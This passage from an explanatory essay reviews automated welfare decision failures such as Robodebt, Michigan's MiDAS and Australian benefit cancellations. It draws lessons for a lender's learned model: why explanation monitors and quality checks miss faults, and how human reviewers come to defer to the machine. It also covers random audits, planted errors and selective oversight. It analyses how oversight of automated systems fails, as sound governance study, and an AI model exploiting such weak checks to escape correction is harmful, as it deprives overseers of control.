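If cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but found that by March 2024 it knew enough to do so. Pausing would only have meant that people kept their benefits while the lawyers finished. The Ombudsman concluded that by continuing, the department had passed the risk to the people it was supposed to help.

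Both agencies had quality checks, but these missed the fault because staff assumed that the automation was lawful and so compared decisions with the agencies' own rules. The department's fix for two earlier software errors created a third, which applied 99 wrong penalties to 73 people. The lender should therefore test any repair on old cases before it restarts the system.

Compensation was slow and laborious. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) judged the process unfair, because people who wanted more had to find evidence of losses from up to three years earlier, and the department's first letter didn't include the cancellation date. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, the benefits agency was still threatening cancellation in its letters.

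This probably happens in more than one department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) reports that other agencies also failed to correct large-scale errors on their own initiative. Some errors go on for many years before anyone finds them. Austaxpolicy describes one in which the benefits agency unlawfully divided people's earnings between payment periods from about 2003 to December 2020.

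### What carries over to learned models

All three systems largely followed rules that people had written. Anyone could have explained a Robodebt bill faithfully in one sentence. A monitor that compared each month's explanations with the previous month's would probably not have raised an alarm, because the scheme used averaging from the beginning. The cancellations resemble concept drift, because only the correct answer had changed. A learned model can fail in both ways, and its explanations would give no more warning.

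A small random audit would have exposed MiDAS if the auditors had weekly wage records. Even at an error rate of 47.5%, a random sample of five cases has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong finding. But if the auditors had checked only whether the program averaged correctly, every case would have passed, just as the cancellations passed the Australian quality checks.

Faults in learned models are harder to repair. Once officials accepted that averaging was wrong, they could look for every debt that used it. If the lender's model has learned to penalise maternity pay through a combination of 12 inputs, the lender has no single rule to search for. It has to build a corrected model, rerun all past applications and compare the results, and some of the differences will have nothing to do with the fault. Outside review is also a weaker safeguard. The Royal Commission wants agencies to make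 their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could spot averaging within minutes but would need much longer with a model of 200 interacting inputs.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In Michigan, the review found that 93% of the program's own findings it examined were wrong, compared with 47.5% of those involving staff. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap. Most of the wrong findings that involved staff came from the averaging, a mistake reviewers will repeat if they apply the program's rule.

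A person was involved in every one of the Australian cancellations, but only to decide whether to record a failure, which the software then acted on. The government has since announced $44 million for the system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). The money will help if those people can decide whether to cancel, but it will do little if they still only record failures.

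Deference is a problem even when reviewers have real authority. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians chose worse treatments after wrong advice, and recruiters and lenders followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. People can also reject good advice, as Zhu notes in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, a set of slides from Australia's national science agency. The slides cite a 2024 meta-analysis as evidence that adding a person doesn't guarantee better decisions, but they include no measurements of their own.

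When most alarms are false, a reviewer can be right most of the time by always agreeing with the machine. Of the lender's 516 flagged decisions, 396 are correct, so this reviewer would be right 77% of the time. If the model improves until only 12 of 412 flagged decisions are wrong, the reviewer would be right 97% of the time and still catch no errors. Planting errors among the flagged decisions would reveal that the reviewer was missing them.

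If the payroll fault adds 400 cases to the usual 616, seven reviewers will have about 3.3 minutes for each case instead of five. The lender should decide before a fault occurs which work to postpone, because otherwise reviewers will rush every case.

These limits are the best argument for selective oversight. If the seven reviewers had to approve all 20,000 decisions, they would have ten seconds for each, which is too little time to read a payslip. Zhu argues for selective human audits and complains that organisations often have human review without evaluating whether it works. The lender gets more from five minutes on each of 616 cases than from ten seconds on every case, provided that some of the 616 are chosen at random.

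The serious objection is that people who rarely make decisions forget how to make them. Reviewers who see mostly flagged cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like. These losses would matter most on the day the automatic system stops and loan officers have to decide 400 applications without a score.

Keeping reviewers in practice takes less work than having them review everything. If each day they decide the 100 random cases before seeing the machine's answers, each reviewer gets about 14 ordinary cases to practise on. The lender should also switch one supplier's applications to manual handling for a day every few months, even when nothing is wrong. If the officers can't keep up or their decisions vary widely, the lender doesn't have a working fallback.
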